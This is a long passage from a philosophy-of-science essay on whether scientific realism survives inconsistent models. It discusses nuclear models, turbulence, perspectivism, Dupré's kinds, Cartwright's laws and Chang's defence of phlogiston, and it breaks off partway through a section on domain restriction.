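In Bohr's version of the liquid drop model, nucleons constantly collide with their neighbours and share their energy, whereas in the shell model a nucleon crosses the nucleus with hardly any collisions. The liquid drop is also classical and has no discrete energy levels, but the shell model uses such levels in all its explanations. In *Perspectival modeling*, Massimi (2018) adds a third picture, the cluster model, in which nucleons form small groups with equal, even numbers of protons and neutrons.

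Morrison pointed out that physicists know the nucleus is a quantum object, so the liquid-drop model cannot be right as it stands. But the shell model, which does treat the nucleus as a quantum object, does not always give successful predictions or explanations.

However, the formula assumes much less than Bohr's picture. It needs a short-range attraction, a constant density, a surface and electric repulsion, none of which requires nucleons to collide. The fourth term even comes partly from quantum mechanics, because surplus neutrons have to go into higher energy levels. Someone could therefore accept everything the calculation for lead-208 relied on and still deny that the nucleus is a classical liquid.

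### Why turbulence is less of a problem

Morrison did not think that having many models is always a problem for realists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she regarded the models of turbulent flow as complementary because they can all provide useful information about the fluid despite their different idealisations.

Engineers agree on the basic equations for a flowing liquid, the Navier–Stokes equations, but following every eddy in a pipe or round a wing would take far too much computation. So they split the velocity at each point into an average and a fluctuation, and average the equations. This leaves an extra term, ⟨u′v′⟩, the average product of the fluctuations in two directions, and the averaged equations do not determine its value. Thermopedia describes how engineers fill the gap. The simplest models assume that the eddies act like extra viscosity:

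−⟨u′v′⟩ = ν dU/dy

Here U is the average velocity, y is the distance across the flow, and ν is the "eddy viscosity", which the modeller calculates from an assumed mixing length. More elaborate models add an equation for the energy of the turbulence, and sometimes another for the size of the eddies. *Summary Chart of Incompressible Flow Turbulence Models* (Cimbala 2008) arranges the models from the simplest to the most complex.

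These models also contradict one another, since they can give different values for the same term. But they disagree about how best to approximate equations that everybody accepts, as do the treatments of quantum damping that Cartwright discussed. For simple flows, we can solve the full equations by computer and see which model comes closest. Morrison worried about the nucleus because there was no comparable account of how its models are related.

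### Using the models without believing them

One response is to use each model where it works and believe none of them. Physicists often sound as if they do this. Inglis (1969), in *Nuclear models*, wrote that each model is a useful simplification in the right circumstances. But this does not commit him to instrumentalism, because a simplification can still be roughly right.

The main difficulty for the instrumentalist is that the liquid-drop model worked on a problem it was not designed for. In 1939 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used it to explain how a uranium nucleus can split. The formula above shows why this releases energy. If uranium-236 divides into two equal halves, the extra surface raises the energy by about 177 MeV, but moving the protons apart lowers it by about 360 MeV. The split therefore releases about 184 MeV, close to the roughly 200 MeV that physicists measure. A realist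 can say that this worked because nuclei really do have something like surface tension and really do contain protons that repel each other. Someone who regards the formula only as a summary of binding energies can do the same subtraction, but cannot explain why the nucleus should divide like an overcharged drop.

Morrison's own argument also supports instrumentalism only about the models. She assumes that there is a nucleus with a definite structure, and she rejects the classical drop because the nucleus is a quantum object. Both claims are about something unobservable. An instrumentalist about all of physics could not accept them as true, but could still use her argument against realists, who do accept them.

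### Truth from a perspective

Perspectivism is the view that scientific knowledge always comes from some limited standpoint but can still be knowledge of the world. Ronald Giere developed it in *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006) as a middle way between realism and the view that scientists construct the facts. He compared scientific instruments and models to colour vision, which depends on both the light and our eyes. A CAT scan of a brain shows its structure and a PET scan shows its activity, and neither is the one correct picture. Giere thought that a model is similar to its target in certain respects and for certain purposes, and that claims are true only relative to a perspective.

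Brain scans are an easy case, because a brain has both a structure and a pattern of activity. A scan that shows only one of these is incomplete, but what it shows is still true. Chakravartty (2010), in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*, argues that such cases give no support to the idea that truth is relative. Similarly, the Mercator projection shows the shapes of countries better than the Peters projection, which shows their relative areas better, but we can say this only because countries have shapes and areas that do not depend on any map.

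Perspectivism becomes controversial when it says that we can know only what is true from some perspective. Chakravartty distinguishes two reasons someone might give for this. One is that facts that don't depend on a perspective are beyond our reach, and the other is that there are no such facts. Giere told Chakravartty that he preferred something like the first.

The nucleus is a much harder case for Giere than the brain. Morrison took him to mean that the nucleus is a classical object from the perspective of the liquid-drop model and a quantum object from the perspective of the shell model. But physicists think the classical description is false and use it anyway. She concluded that perspectivism here is "simply a re-branded version of instrumentalism".

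The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Giere would reject Morrison's assumption that the nucleus has definite properties apart from any model. This protects him from contradiction. But if the claim that nuclei are quantum objects is itself true only from a perspective, his only reason to prefer it to the claim that they are classical is that it is more useful. Morrison's charge seems fair against the view that truth is relative to a model. It does not apply to someone who says only that each model is similar to the nucleus in some respects, but that person then has to say which respects, as any realist would.

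Michela Massimi, the most prominent recent defender of perspectivism, argues that the problem of inconsistent models rests on assumptions nobody has to accept. She reconstructs it roughly like this:

1. A model is true if features of the model match essential features of its target.
2. According to perspectivism, several models of the same target can be true.
3. Models of the nucleus attribute incompatible essential features to it.
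4. Nothing can have incompatible essential features.
5. So perspectivism is incompatible with realism.

She rejects the first premise. A toy model of the Forth Bridge, or a picture of it on a stamp, matches the bridge in many ways but is not a scientific model. So matching is not enough to make something a scientific model. But a realist could agree and still hold that a true scientific model has to match its target.

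The contradiction also doesn't depend on whether colliding is essential to nucleons or on what we think truth is. "Nucleons constantly collide" and "nucleons hardly ever collide" cannot both be true of the same nucleus. A referee raised a similar objection, and Massimi answered that anyone who avoids the problem by weakening the idea of representation also weakens realism. That is a reason not to weaken it, but it does not remove the contradiction.

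Massimi proposes that some models describe possibilities. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider use models of particles that may not exist to decide what to look for and what they can rule out. Two such models do not contradict each other, because each describes only how things might be. If experiments exclude them all, physicists have still learned something about the world. This is a good account of the search for new particles. But Massimi herself contrasts these models with models of things already known to exist, and models of lead nuclei are of the second kind.

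She returned to the nucleus in her 2022 book, *Perspectival Realism*. According to a review, she describes how mineralogists, chemists and others, working from different perspectives, established a stable pattern in the abundance of different isotopes. Physicists then needed a model of the nucleus to explain why some nuclei are stable and others are not. She calls models "inferential blueprints", which people use to draw conclusions about the world from data. Her account explains how evidence from several fields can support a single model, but it does less to explain how two models that disagree about the motion of nucleons could both be right.

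More recent defences of perspectivism tend to revise the account of what scientific knowledge is about. In *Ecological Perspectivism*, Malavolta e Silva, Moreira de Carvalho and Sabadin Ferreira (2025) borrow from psychology the idea of an affordance, a possibility of interaction that the world offers to a creature with certain abilities, as a chair offers us somewhere to sit. They argue that scientific knowledge is about affordances, which depend partly on scientists' instruments and skills.

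The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites Holly Andersen's *The Density of Structure* (2025) as a defence of the view that perspectivism and realism are compatible. In *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, Andersen rejects the choice between pluralism and realism as a false dichotomy and approaches the question through patterns. This approach suits the nuclear case up to a point. The measured binding energies contain both a smooth trend, which the liquid-drop formula captures, and jumps at the magic numbers, which the shell model captures. Both patterns are real, and they are compatible. Critics object that almost anything can count as a pattern, and Andersen replies that we should use scientific method, not the definition of a pattern, to decide which patterns to take seriously. But neither pattern by itself settles whether nucleons collide, which is the point on which the two models contradict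 each other.

### One nucleus with several dispositions

Chakravartty thinks that a realist can accept most of what perspectivists say about models without making truth relative. He builds on Alexander Rueger's suggestion that apparently conflicting models describe how a thing appears in different contexts. Chakravartty explains this in terms of dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances. Salt dissolves in fresh water but not in water already saturated with salt. This doesn't make salt both soluble and insoluble, or make its solubility depend on our perspective, because salt has one disposition that shows itself only in some circumstances. Similarly, physicists model water as a continuous medium to explain waves and as a collection of particles to explain how a dye spreads. On Chakravartty's account, each model describes how water behaves in a certain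 kind of situation, and these facts are true from every perspective.

Chakravartty's examples are everyday substances and light, but nuclei also respond differently to different treatment. Gamma rays of about 13.5 MeV make the protons in lead-208 swing back and forth against the neutrons, as if two fluids were sloshing through each other. A fast electron can knock a single proton out of the same nucleus, with an energy that shows which shell the proton came from.

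But the two models also disagree about an undisturbed nucleus. Binding energy is a property of lead-208 in its lowest state, not of its behaviour in a particular experiment. In that state, its nucleons either collide frequently or they don't. Salt doesn't raise this problem, because it doesn't both dissolve and fail to dissolve in the same water at the same time.

Chakravartty also says that readers who distrust dispositions may replace them with conditional statements, such as "if we shine gamma rays on the nucleus, it absorbs them at this energy". But an anti-realist like van Fraassen could accept many such statements as claims about what our instruments will record. For a more substantial realism, we need to know what makes the nucleus respond in both ways. Chemists have this kind of knowledge about salt, because they can explain when it dissolves by the forces between its ions and the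 water molecules. Chakravartty calls such knowledge a bonus and not a requirement, but the realist needs it for the nucleus.

### Do the models conflict only in their idealisations?

Realists often say that two models conflict only in their idealisations, which nobody believes. A physicist who ignores friction in one calculation and air resistance in another does not hold conflicting views about the world. In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), Angela Potochnik argues that scientists use idealisations to bring out the causal patterns that interest them. Biologists who approach the same phenomenon differently may therefore be interested in different causes without disagreeing about the facts.

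Collin Rice develops a different version in "Universality and the Problem of Inconsistent Models", a chapter in Massimi and McCoy's collection *Understanding Perspectivism*. Universality means that physically different systems tend to behave alike because most of their details make no difference. The liquid drop illustrates this. In any large cluster of particles with a short-range attraction and a fixed density, one part of the energy grows with the volume and another with the surface area. This is true of water, liquid helium and nuclei, although helium is a quantum liquid and water for most purposes is not. The liquid-drop model can therefore be right about how the energy depends on size even if it is wrong about how the particles move.

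This seems to me the most promising reply on the nucleus so far, but idealisations are deliberate, and Bohr did not intend his picture of colliding nucleons as one. In 1936 he proposed it as a serious account of nuclear reactions and used it to argue against models with independent orbits. Physicists came to regard it as an idealisation only when they had reason to think it false. A realist who calls assumptions idealisations only after they fail cannot tell us which assumptions of today's models to believe.

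Rice thinks that idealisations often distort a model as a whole, so that we cannot separate its accurate parts from its inaccurate ones. If he is right, a realist can believe what the model implies about how one quantity depends on another, but not much of its description of the things involved.

### Waiting for a better theory

Another way to keep realism is to treat the conflict as temporary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this view of competing explanations to John Beatty and Philip Kitcher. The philosopher Stéphanie Ruphy is less optimistic. According to Massimi's review of her 2016 book, *Scientific Pluralism Reconsidered*, Ruphy argues that compatible models should remain our "epistemic horizon" but also describes conflicts that seem likely to last.

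One of Ruphy's examples is the Millennium Run, a large computer simulation of how galaxies and clusters of galaxies formed. Its makers had to choose models of the universe's expansion, its contents and how galaxies form, and at several stages they could have chosen a rival with similar support. Ruphy thinks that different choices might well have led to a different simulation that fitted the observations just as closely. Another example is the two rival models of the Milky Way, SKY and Besançon. She concludes that the success of such composite models is a poor guide to their accuracy, and that we can learn from them only what the universe may be like.

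Someone who calls a conflict temporary is making a prediction, and we can check how well the prediction has turned out for the nucleus.

### What nuclear physicists have done since

Physicists had resolved part of the conflict long before Morrison wrote. Around 1950 Victor Weisskopf explained how nucleons could attract each other strongly and still move almost freely. When two particles collide, they normally change to new states. In a nucleus in its lowest state, other nucleons already occupy nearly all the states they could move into, so most collisions cannot happen. The dense packing that the liquid-drop formula requires is therefore compatible with the orbits of the shell model. In the 1950s Aage Bohr, Niels Bohr's son, and Ben Mottelson developed a model in which nucleons orbit inside a nucleus that can rotate and vibrate as a whole.

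The shell model has also changed, and few physicists now treat the nucleons as fully independent. As *The Nuclear Shell Model 70 Years after Its Advent* describes, they follow a limited number of nucleons and adjust the forces between them to account for what the model leaves out. Experiments that use electrons to knock single protons out of nuclei showed why this was necessary. The protons come from the expected orbits, but only about two-thirds as often as they would if they moved independently.

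For a long time physicists chose the adjusted forces to fit the nuclei they wanted to describe, but now they can often derive them. They start with a description of the forces between two and three nucleons, with constants fitted mainly to collisions between nucleons and to very light nuclei. They then calculate the properties of heavier nuclei by approximately solving the equations of quantum mechanics. In 2021 Ragnar Stroberg and colleagues calculated the energies of nearly 700 isotopes from helium to iron, using a shell model whose forces they had derived this way rather than adjusted nucleus by nucleus.

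A year later Baishan Hu and colleagues calculated properties of lead-208 itself, including how far its neutrons extend beyond its protons. They first tested a billion versions of the nuclear force on light nuclei, then used 34 that passed for the lead calculations.

The same kind of calculation also recovers much of the liquid drop model. The constant in the first term of Weizsäcker's formula, 15.75 MeV, is roughly the binding energy per nucleon of an imaginary nucleus so large that its surface has no effect, with equal numbers of protons and neutrons and no electric repulsion. Calculations from the forces between nucleons can come close to this value and to the right density. But physicists often prefer versions of the force that get these quantities right, which makes the agreement less impressive.

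Even the cluster model conflicts less with the shell model than it seemed to. In 2023 Shihang Shen and colleagues simulated the carbon-12 nucleus using a simple force between nucleons. In several of its states they found three clusters, each of two protons and two neutrons, arranged in a triangle. They could also describe these states in terms of nucleons moving from one shell-model orbit to another, so in these states the two seemingly incompatible pictures were compatible.

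So far, the calculations' uncertainty for the total binding energy of lead-208 has been greater than the 12 MeV difference between the liquid-drop formula and the measured value. Physicists still predict the masses of heavy nuclei more accurately with descendants of Strutinsky's method, which combines the two older models and fits the result to data. The nuclear forces used in the calculations are also a simplified description of what quarks and gluons do, so the calculations explain nuclei only one level deeper than the older models do.

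### Does this answer the argument?

We can now answer most of this question for the nucleus. Morrison was right that we could not learn from predictive success alone which parts of the nuclear models to believe. But physicists now have independent grounds for saying that nuclei contain nucleons in orbits, that these orbits are not fully independent, and that the nuclear force gives nuclei a nearly constant density and something like surface tension. They also have grounds for rejecting the idea that nuclei are classical liquids. Both older models were partly right, and their correct parts are compatible.

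The outcome does not show that success is a reliable sign of truth. The liquid-drop model had its greatest success in 1939, when it was used to explain fission. Many physicists at the time also believed Bohr's view that nucleons collide frequently, and anyone who inferred from the explanation of fission that the whole picture was true made a mistake. A more careful realist could have avoided it by asking which assumptions the calculation used, since Meitner and Frisch needed surface tension and electric repulsion but not frequent collisions. That test does not require hindsight, although it is harder to apply to a computer simulation with many interacting parts than to a formula with five terms.

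One resolved conflict does not show that the others will end the same way. Nuclear physicists had advantages that many scientists lack. They already accepted quantum mechanics as the theory to judge any model of the nucleus against, and they could study the force between two nucleons separately from the large nuclei they wanted to explain. Cosmologists have nothing comparable for choosing between two simulations of the universe that fit the same observations. Until they do, they can suspend judgement where the successful simulations differ and believe what those simulations have in common, provided they have evidence for it beyond the fact that every modeller assumed it.

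## Can a pluralist be a realist?

Several of the philosophers who did most to show that science is disunified call themselves realists. John Dupré thinks organisms and other things fall into many overlapping kinds, all real. Nancy Cartwright thinks the laws of physics are true, but only where the world resembles physicists' models. Hasok Chang thinks two rival systems of chemistry can both contain truth because chemists can do things successfully with each, and he defends this by changing what "true" means.

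### Dupré's overlapping kinds

Dupré's first paper, published in 1981, criticised Hilary Putnam's account of words such as "lemon". Putnam held that the word refers to everything with the same hidden nature as the fruits people first called lemons, and he took that nature to be genetic. In *Disorder*, Dupré (2025) gives the example of the Meyer lemon, a cross between a citron and a hybrid of a mandarin and a pomelo. It is a lemon in ordinary English, but it does not share a genetic essence with all other lemons. Similarly, carpenters use "cedar" for rot-resistant woods from a relative of the pine, a juniper and a cypress.

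Scientific classifications are not much tidier. Dupré reports that biologists use more than two dozen concepts of a species. On one, a species is a group whose members breed with each other and not with outsiders. This concept does not work for bacteria, which reproduce by dividing, and it works badly for many plants, which often hybridise. On another concept, a species is a branch of the tree of life. If a volcanic eruption splits a population in two, biologists who use this concept may eventually count two species even though the organisms on either side are still very similar. An ecologist who wants to know what eats what may not need the distinction.

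Dupré called his view "promiscuous realism". In *The Disorder of Things* (1993) he wrote that there are "countless legitimate, objectively grounded ways of classifying objects in the world". The best one depends on what we want to know and on the organisms we are studying. He thinks evolution makes a single correct classification unlikely. If we traced a tortoise's ancestors back to the last one it shares with an oak, then followed the oak's line forward, we would find hardly any sudden jumps.

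Wilson (1996), in *Promiscuous Realism*, objects that everyday classifications are irrelevant, because people who talk about lilies or cedars are not trying to discover natural kinds. He also thinks biologists might combine some of their species concepts, for example by defining a species by both ancestry and reproductive isolation. In a reply with the same title, Dupré (1996) points out that separate lineages often interbreed. If biologists enlarged each species to include every group that interbreeds, its members would be too varied for many biological purposes. Separate concepts for each branch of biology would not work either, since ecologists study microbes, plants and birds together. Dupré admits that biologists might one day agree on a single concept, but thinks this is unlikely.

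Critics also complain that promiscuous realists claim too little. If every useful classification picks out real kinds, calling a kind real seems to add nothing to calling it useful. Magnus discusses the view in a chapter of *Scientific Enquiry and Natural Kinds* entitled "The menace of triviality". In *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, Chakravartty (2022) makes a general version of the complaint, arguing that philosophers who define kinds by their usefulness to us often end up as conventionalists, whatever they call themselves. A realist about kinds should hold that the categories themselves exist whether or not anyone thinks they do. Conventionalists deny this, but they agree that some categories help us predict and explain.

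Dupré can answer that kinds reflect properties, often clusters of properties, that things really have. Seeing one orca eat a seal is a reason to expect other orcas to eat seals, whereas seeing an animal born on a Tuesday eat a seal is no reason to expect the same of other animals born on a Tuesday. But a conventionalist can also believe that things have these properties, so the complaint seems right about kinds. It is still a weak objection to scientific realism, which requires what scientists say about orcas to be true but does not require the category "orca" to exist in its own right.

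One of Dupré's examples from economics shows how a classification can depend on our purposes while the resulting claims are simply true. The rate of inflation depends on which goods economists include and how much weight they give each one. Suppose that food and housing become 8 per cent dearer and luxuries 2 per cent cheaper. A poor household that spends 90 per cent of its money on food and housing faces inflation of

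0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 2 = 7 per cent

while a rich one that spends 40 per cent on them faces

0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 2 = 2 per cent

A government setting pensions has to decide which figure matters, and that is partly a question of values. But both figures are correct, and neither contradicts the other.

### Cartwright's banknote

Cartwright's *The Dappled World* (1999) is about laws. Its best-known example comes from Otto Neurath of the Vienna Circle. A thousand-mark banknote falls in a city square, and the wind blows it about before it lands. Newton's second law, F = ma, is supposed to apply to the note as much as to a steel ball falling in a vacuum, but no physicist can predict where the note will land.

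The natural response is that the wind exerts forces on the note that are too complicated to work out in advance. Suppose the note has a mass of one gram and at some moment accelerates upwards at 2 metres per second squared. If the second law holds, the air must be pushing it upwards with a force of

0.001 × (9.8 + 2) ≈ 0.012 newtons

Hoefer's *For Fundamentalism* (2003) explains why this does not satisfy Cartwright. The physicist has calculated the force by assuming the law, so the result is no evidence that the law is true of the note. Such evidence would require a model that gave the force without assuming the law, and Cartwright thinks physics has none. In *The Dethronement of Laws in Science*, she compares similar reasoning about a hammered metal bar to psychoanalysis, in which an analyst can infer an unconscious desire from the odd behaviour it is supposed to explain.

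She concludes that the laws of physics are true *ceteris paribus*, or "other things being equal". She means that a law holds where the concepts of physics can describe everything that affects the outcome. Physicists often have to create such conditions. The Stanford Gravity Probe experiment put four gyroscopes into space to test a prediction of general relativity, and its designers spent more than twenty years trying to exclude every other influence on how the gyroscopes turned.

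Outside such conditions, Cartwright thinks, we should still believe in capacities. A mass has the capacity to attract other masses, and a magnet has the capacity to lift a piece of metal, even when other influences prevent them from doing so. In *Against 'The System'*, she describes losing the back of an earring between the floorboards and sending her daughter for a magnet, which "may just lift it". She argues that we can understand and test claims like this without supposing that some exact law covers everything that happens under the floor.

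Cartwright now separates whether a law is true from how much of the world it governs, which she calls its "dominion". She accepts that precise predictions and working technology support the laws' truth. But all these successes come from places where physicists can describe the relevant causes, so she thinks they are little evidence about anywhere else.

The banknote may not be as far beyond physics as Cartwright suggests. In 2004 Umberto Pesavento and Jane Wang calculated how a thin plate flutters and tumbles as it falls through a still fluid. They derived the forces from the equations of fluid flow rather than inferring them from the plate's path. Their calculation was in two dimensions and had no wind, so it does not predict where a note will land in a square, but it does show that scientists can later develop a model that was once missing.

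### Hoefer's hydrogen atom

Hoefer believes that some mathematical laws hold everywhere and without exception. He admits that most applications of quantum mechanics look much as Cartwright says, with physicists choosing whatever approximations work. But the Schrödinger equation has an exact solution for the hydrogen atom, which consists of one proton and one electron. It allows the atom only certain energies:

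Eₙ = −13.6/n² electronvolts, where n = 1, 2, 3, …

An atom that drops from the third level to the second therefore gives off light with an energy of 13.6/4 − 13.6/9 ≈ 1.89 electronvolts. This is red light with a wavelength of about 656 nanometres, and glowing hydrogen emits it.

Hoefer argues that talk of capacities cannot replace the equation here. Opposite charges have the capacity to attract each other, so we would expect the electron to fall into the proton. We could add that the two have a capacity to form stable atoms, but that only restates what we wanted to explain. To say anything more we have to write down the equation and solve it.

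The match is not quite as perfect as Hoefer suggests. The Schrödinger equation leaves out relativity and the electron's spin, and the red line is a group of lines about 0.014 nanometres apart. Paul Dirac's 1928 equation largely explained this splitting. The mismatch only slightly weakens Hoefer's case, because he expects physicists to replace today's laws with more accurate ones that are also mathematical.

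Hoefer argues from simplicity that the laws that hold for the atom also hold for the banknote. Matter outside the laboratory consists of the same few kinds of particle as matter inside it, so the simplest hypothesis is that the same laws govern both. This doesn't mean that anyone could derive biology or meteorology from physics. Hoefer thinks Cartwright in effect demands such derivations when she asks for a model before she will believe that a law holds in, say, the cylinder of a car engine. He calls her restriction "a flat unwillingness to induce anything at all".

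In her published reply, Cartwright said she was willing to go further than that, and to believe a theory wherever its concepts correctly describe every relevant feature of the situation. Hydrogen atoms in different places are subject to different influences, and she doubted that physicists could represent all of them in Schrödinger's equation. They have represented some. In 1926 Schrödinger added a term for an electric field and calculated how the field splits hydrogen's spectral lines. Cartwright could say that this is the sort of influence physicists know how to describe. But the wind also consists of atoms, and she gives no example of an influence on a banknote that we have reason to think is of a different sort. The lack of a model for the banknote is weak evidence that such an influence exists.

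Even if Hoefer is right, that does not help a realist about present-day physics very much. He believes that quantum mechanics and general relativity are both false, though close to the truth in many places, and nobody has yet found the laws he thinks are universal. He concedes that if physics could never improve on its current theories, Cartwright's account would be more accurate than his. She is arguably more of a realist about current laws, since she thinks they may be true within their limits.

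### The case of phlogiston

Chang's main example is a theory that most people regard as simply wrong. In the early eighteenth century the German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl taught that everything that burns contains phlogiston, which escapes as it burns. Metals contain it too, and when one rusts, or a chemist roasts it in air, it loses its phlogiston and leaves a powder called a calx. Charcoal burns away almost completely, so it must be rich in phlogiston, and by heating a calx with charcoal we can put the phlogiston back:

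metal → calx + phlogiston

calx + phlogiston (from charcoal) → metal

Phlogiston theory showed what burning, rusting and smelting have in common. According to the theory, a flame goes out in a closed jar because the air can absorb only so much phlogiston. The theory also explained why metals are all shiny and easy to shape although their ores look so different.

The English chemist Joseph Priestley used the phlogiston theory to make discoveries. In 1774 he heated the calx of mercury and obtained a gas in which a candle burned brilliantly. He called it dephlogisticated air, because it seemed able to absorb so much phlogiston. In the early 1780s he suspected that inflammable air, the gas that many metals give off in acid, was phlogiston itself. If so, it should turn a calx into a metal without any charcoal. He heated lead calx in the gas with a burning lens, and as he expected, lead appeared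 and the gas disappeared.

The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier renamed Priestley's first gas oxygen, and he and his colleagues named the second hydrogen. On his theory metals are elements, and a calx is a compound of a metal with oxygen. This explained something awkward for Stahl's followers, that metals get heavier when they turn into calxes. In modern figures, Priestley's experiment with lead goes like this:

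223 g lead oxide + 2 g hydrogen → 207 g lead + 18 g water

The lead weighs less than the calx, although it has supposedly gained phlogiston. Priestley had kept his gas over water, so he did not notice that the experiment also produced water.

Phlogiston's defenders could explain why a metal gains weight when it turns into a calx. In 1784 Henry Cavendish suggested that inflammable air is water with extra phlogiston and dephlogisticated air is water that lacks it. On his theory, the metal loses phlogiston but takes up water. Cavendish thought it would be very hard to decide between his theory and Lavoisier's by experiment. Lavoisier's theory also contained mistakes. He thought the heat of a fire came out of the oxygen gas, which made it hard to explain why gunpowder, whose oxygen is in a solid, burns so fiercely. He also thought all acids contained oxygen, but hydrochloric acid has none. Most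 chemists had nevertheless abandoned phlogiston by about 1800.

In *Is Water H₂O?* (2012) Chang argues that they abandoned it too soon. He compares the two sides as systems of practice, meaning sets of activities, such as experiments and calculations, that work together towards certain aims. Lavoisier's system was good at keeping track of weights, while the older one was better at explaining why metals are alike. Chang suggests that if chemists had kept both they might have arrived sooner at the ideas of chemical energy and the electron. When magnesium burns, chemists now say, it gives up electrons and the oxygen takes them:

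2Mg → 2Mg²⁺ + 4e⁻

O₂ + 4e⁻ → 2O²⁻

Loosely held electrons also make metals shiny and easy to shape. So all metals do share something that leaves them when they burn.

Chang developed the philosophical side of this in *Realism for Realistic People* (2022). He holds, roughly, that a statement is true to the extent that we can rely on it in activities that fit together and achieve their aims, and that a thing is real to the extent that we can rely on its existence in the same way. It follows that phlogiston was real to some extent, which Chang accepts. He considers this view realist because nature determines whether an activity succeeds. Heating lead calx with charcoal produces lead, and heating it with sand produces glass, whatever the chemist believes.

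Martin Kusch disputed Chang's history in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (2015). He argued that chemists had overwhelmingly good reasons to prefer Lavoisier, and that Chang oversimplified the debates of the time by treating them as a conflict between two systems.

Priestley's experiment is also a problem for Chang's definition of truth. Priestley relied on the claim that inflammable air was phlogiston, and he got lead. By Chang's standard, his success makes the claim true to some extent. A realist would say that the claim was false and that the experiment worked because hydrogen removes oxygen from the calx. Chang can add that we can do far more by relying on oxygen, so Lavoisier's claims are truer. But that only compares how useful the claims are and does not explain why a mistaken one worked.

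The comparison with electrons doesn't require a new definition of truth either. We can say that phlogiston theorists were right that metals have something in common that they lose when they burn, and wrong that a metal is a compound of its calx and phlogiston. This is the ordinary realist strategy of believing the parts of a theory that produced its success. It keeps what was good in both systems without making "metals are elements" true in one system and "metals are compounds" true in the other.

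### Is this relativism?

Critics suspect that a pluralism like Chang's is really relativism. Epistemic relativists hold that different communities have different standards for good evidence, and that there is no neutral way to rank those standards. Pluralists often reply that relativists must treat all views as equally valid, whereas pluralists can still criticise a system that does not work.

This reply may misdescribe relativists. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Kusch has argued that philosophers who reject the slogan "anything goes" are attacking a position that sophisticated relativists do not hold. Relativists usually accept standards too, as long as those standards belong to a particular context. In a 2021 paper, Sophie Veigl examined the usual ways of distinguishing pluralism from relativism and concluded that they fail. She did not think this should worry pluralists,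 since relativists can also criticize bad science.

A realist can accept relativism about justification but not relativism about truth, at least when two systems contradict each other about the same thing. Suppose Priestley and Lavoisier were each reasonable by their own standards, Priestley because he wanted to explain the properties of metals and Lavoisier because he wanted the weights to balance. Metals could still be elements, and Priestley could still be wrong, although we may be unsure whom to believe. Chang's emphasis on what nature allows us to do rules out the idea that we can make anything true by agreeing on it, but it does not rule out that two contradictory claims might each be true in its own system.

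### Does realism require a unified world?

Dupré and Cartwright need no special definition of truth, because their realism depends on what the world is like. If it really is disordered, then a collection of separate theories may describe it correctly. An anti-realist could argue as follows:

1. If our successful theories were approximately true and the world were unified, the theories would fit together.
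2. They do not fit together.
3. So either the theories are not approximately true or the world is not unified.

The disunity of science supports anti-realism only if we add that the world is unified. In *Ontological disunity and a realism worth having*, Clarke (2005) made a related point against Ross and Spurrett, two realists who seemed convinced that the world must be unified. He thought mainstream realism allows for a disunified world, and he recommended a weaker idea of unification, due to Philip Kitcher, that leaves this possibility open. Ross and Spurrett (2005) responded in *The cognitive and behavioral sciences* by amplifying their case for scientific realism, and their subtitle still referred to "real unity". Clarke seems right about what realism implies, since realism leaves the question of how orderly the world is to our theories. But Ross and Spurrett can still defend unity as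 something scientists have discovered.

Suppose the probability that science is disunified is 0.1 if our theories are true and the world is unified, 0.9 if they are true and the world is disordered, and 0.9 if they are not true.

| | Unified world, true theories | Disordered world, true theories | Theories not true | Realism before | Realism after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects unity | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
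| Expects disorder | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| Rules out unity | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The first three columns of figures give each person's initial probabilities, and the last two give the probability that our theories are true before and after learning that science is disunified. All three people start equally confident in realism, but the evidence reduces their confidence only to the extent that they expected a unified world.

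The first premise is also open to question. On Fodor's account of money, economics would not reduce to physics even if every payment were a physical event that obeyed physical laws. A realist who agrees with him can believe in universal physical laws, as Hoefer does, and still expect the sciences to remain separate.

However, a disordered world does not help a realist account for theories that contradict each other. Such a world may contain organisms that belong to several species, or a banknote whose motion no simple law covers, but the nucleons in a nucleus still cannot collide both constantly and hardly ever.

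Pluralists also cannot use the disorder of the world as an independent argument for realism. Dupré bases his claim that the world is disordered partly on what biologists have found out about species, so he already assumes that biologists are largely right. An agnostic like van Fraassen has no reason to infer from the disunity of science that the world is disordered.

### Pluralism without metaphysics

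Some pluralists prefer to draw no conclusion about the world. Stéphanie Ruphy recommended "metaphysical abstinence" in a 2005 paper on reductionism. She argued that well-known arguments against reduction, including Fodor's and Dupré's, show at most that a reduction is not currently available, and that we should not infer the structure of the world from this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which also refers readers to Baetu (2025), such pluralists make claims about particular sciences at particular times and do not base them on a general metaphysics of disunity. Kellert, Longino and Waters took a similar position in their 2006 collection, leaving open whether a single complete account of nature is possible.

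Cartwright is closer to this position than the title of her book suggests. She says she argues only that the world could lack a single consistent theory of everything and that there is good evidence that it does, not that such a theory is impossible. She admits that she likes the idea of a dappled world but does not offer this as an argument. Her main concern is practical. She thinks people give theories that promise to explain everything more credit than their results justify, and that we should not let a belief in unity affect what we do. She points out that when our lives depend on a new device, we build a prototype and test it, however good the theory behind it.

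Caution makes sense. For example, a pluralist who had concluded from the rival models of the nucleus that nuclei are disorderly would have been wrong.

A pluralist who takes no position on whether one set of laws governs everything can still be a realist about particular theories. Such a pluralist can believe that DNA carries genes and that magnesium gives up electrons when it burns, on the evidence for each claim. They cannot reply to the anti-realist by asserting that the world is disordered, but they can decline to accept the premise that it is unified.

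## May a theory be excused from evidence outside its target domain?

A pluralist who judges each theory on its own evidence must still decide which evidence belongs to each theory. Domain restriction limits a theory's claims to its target domain, so that failures elsewhere do not count against it. Frost-Arnold worried that pluralists could use this restriction to protect bad theories. Whether they can do so depends on what they give up when they restrict a theory.

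### Silence, false predictions and narrowed claims

Suppose some doctors think that a certain bacterium causes every case of a certain fever. They have a drug that kills the bacterium, so they predict that it will cure anyone who has the fever. Someone who says that a piece of evidence lies outside the theory's domain could mean any of three things:

- **Silence.** Some of the patients also have asthma, and the theory implies nothing about why.
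- **A false prediction.** The drug cures adults but not children, although the theory implies that it will cure both.
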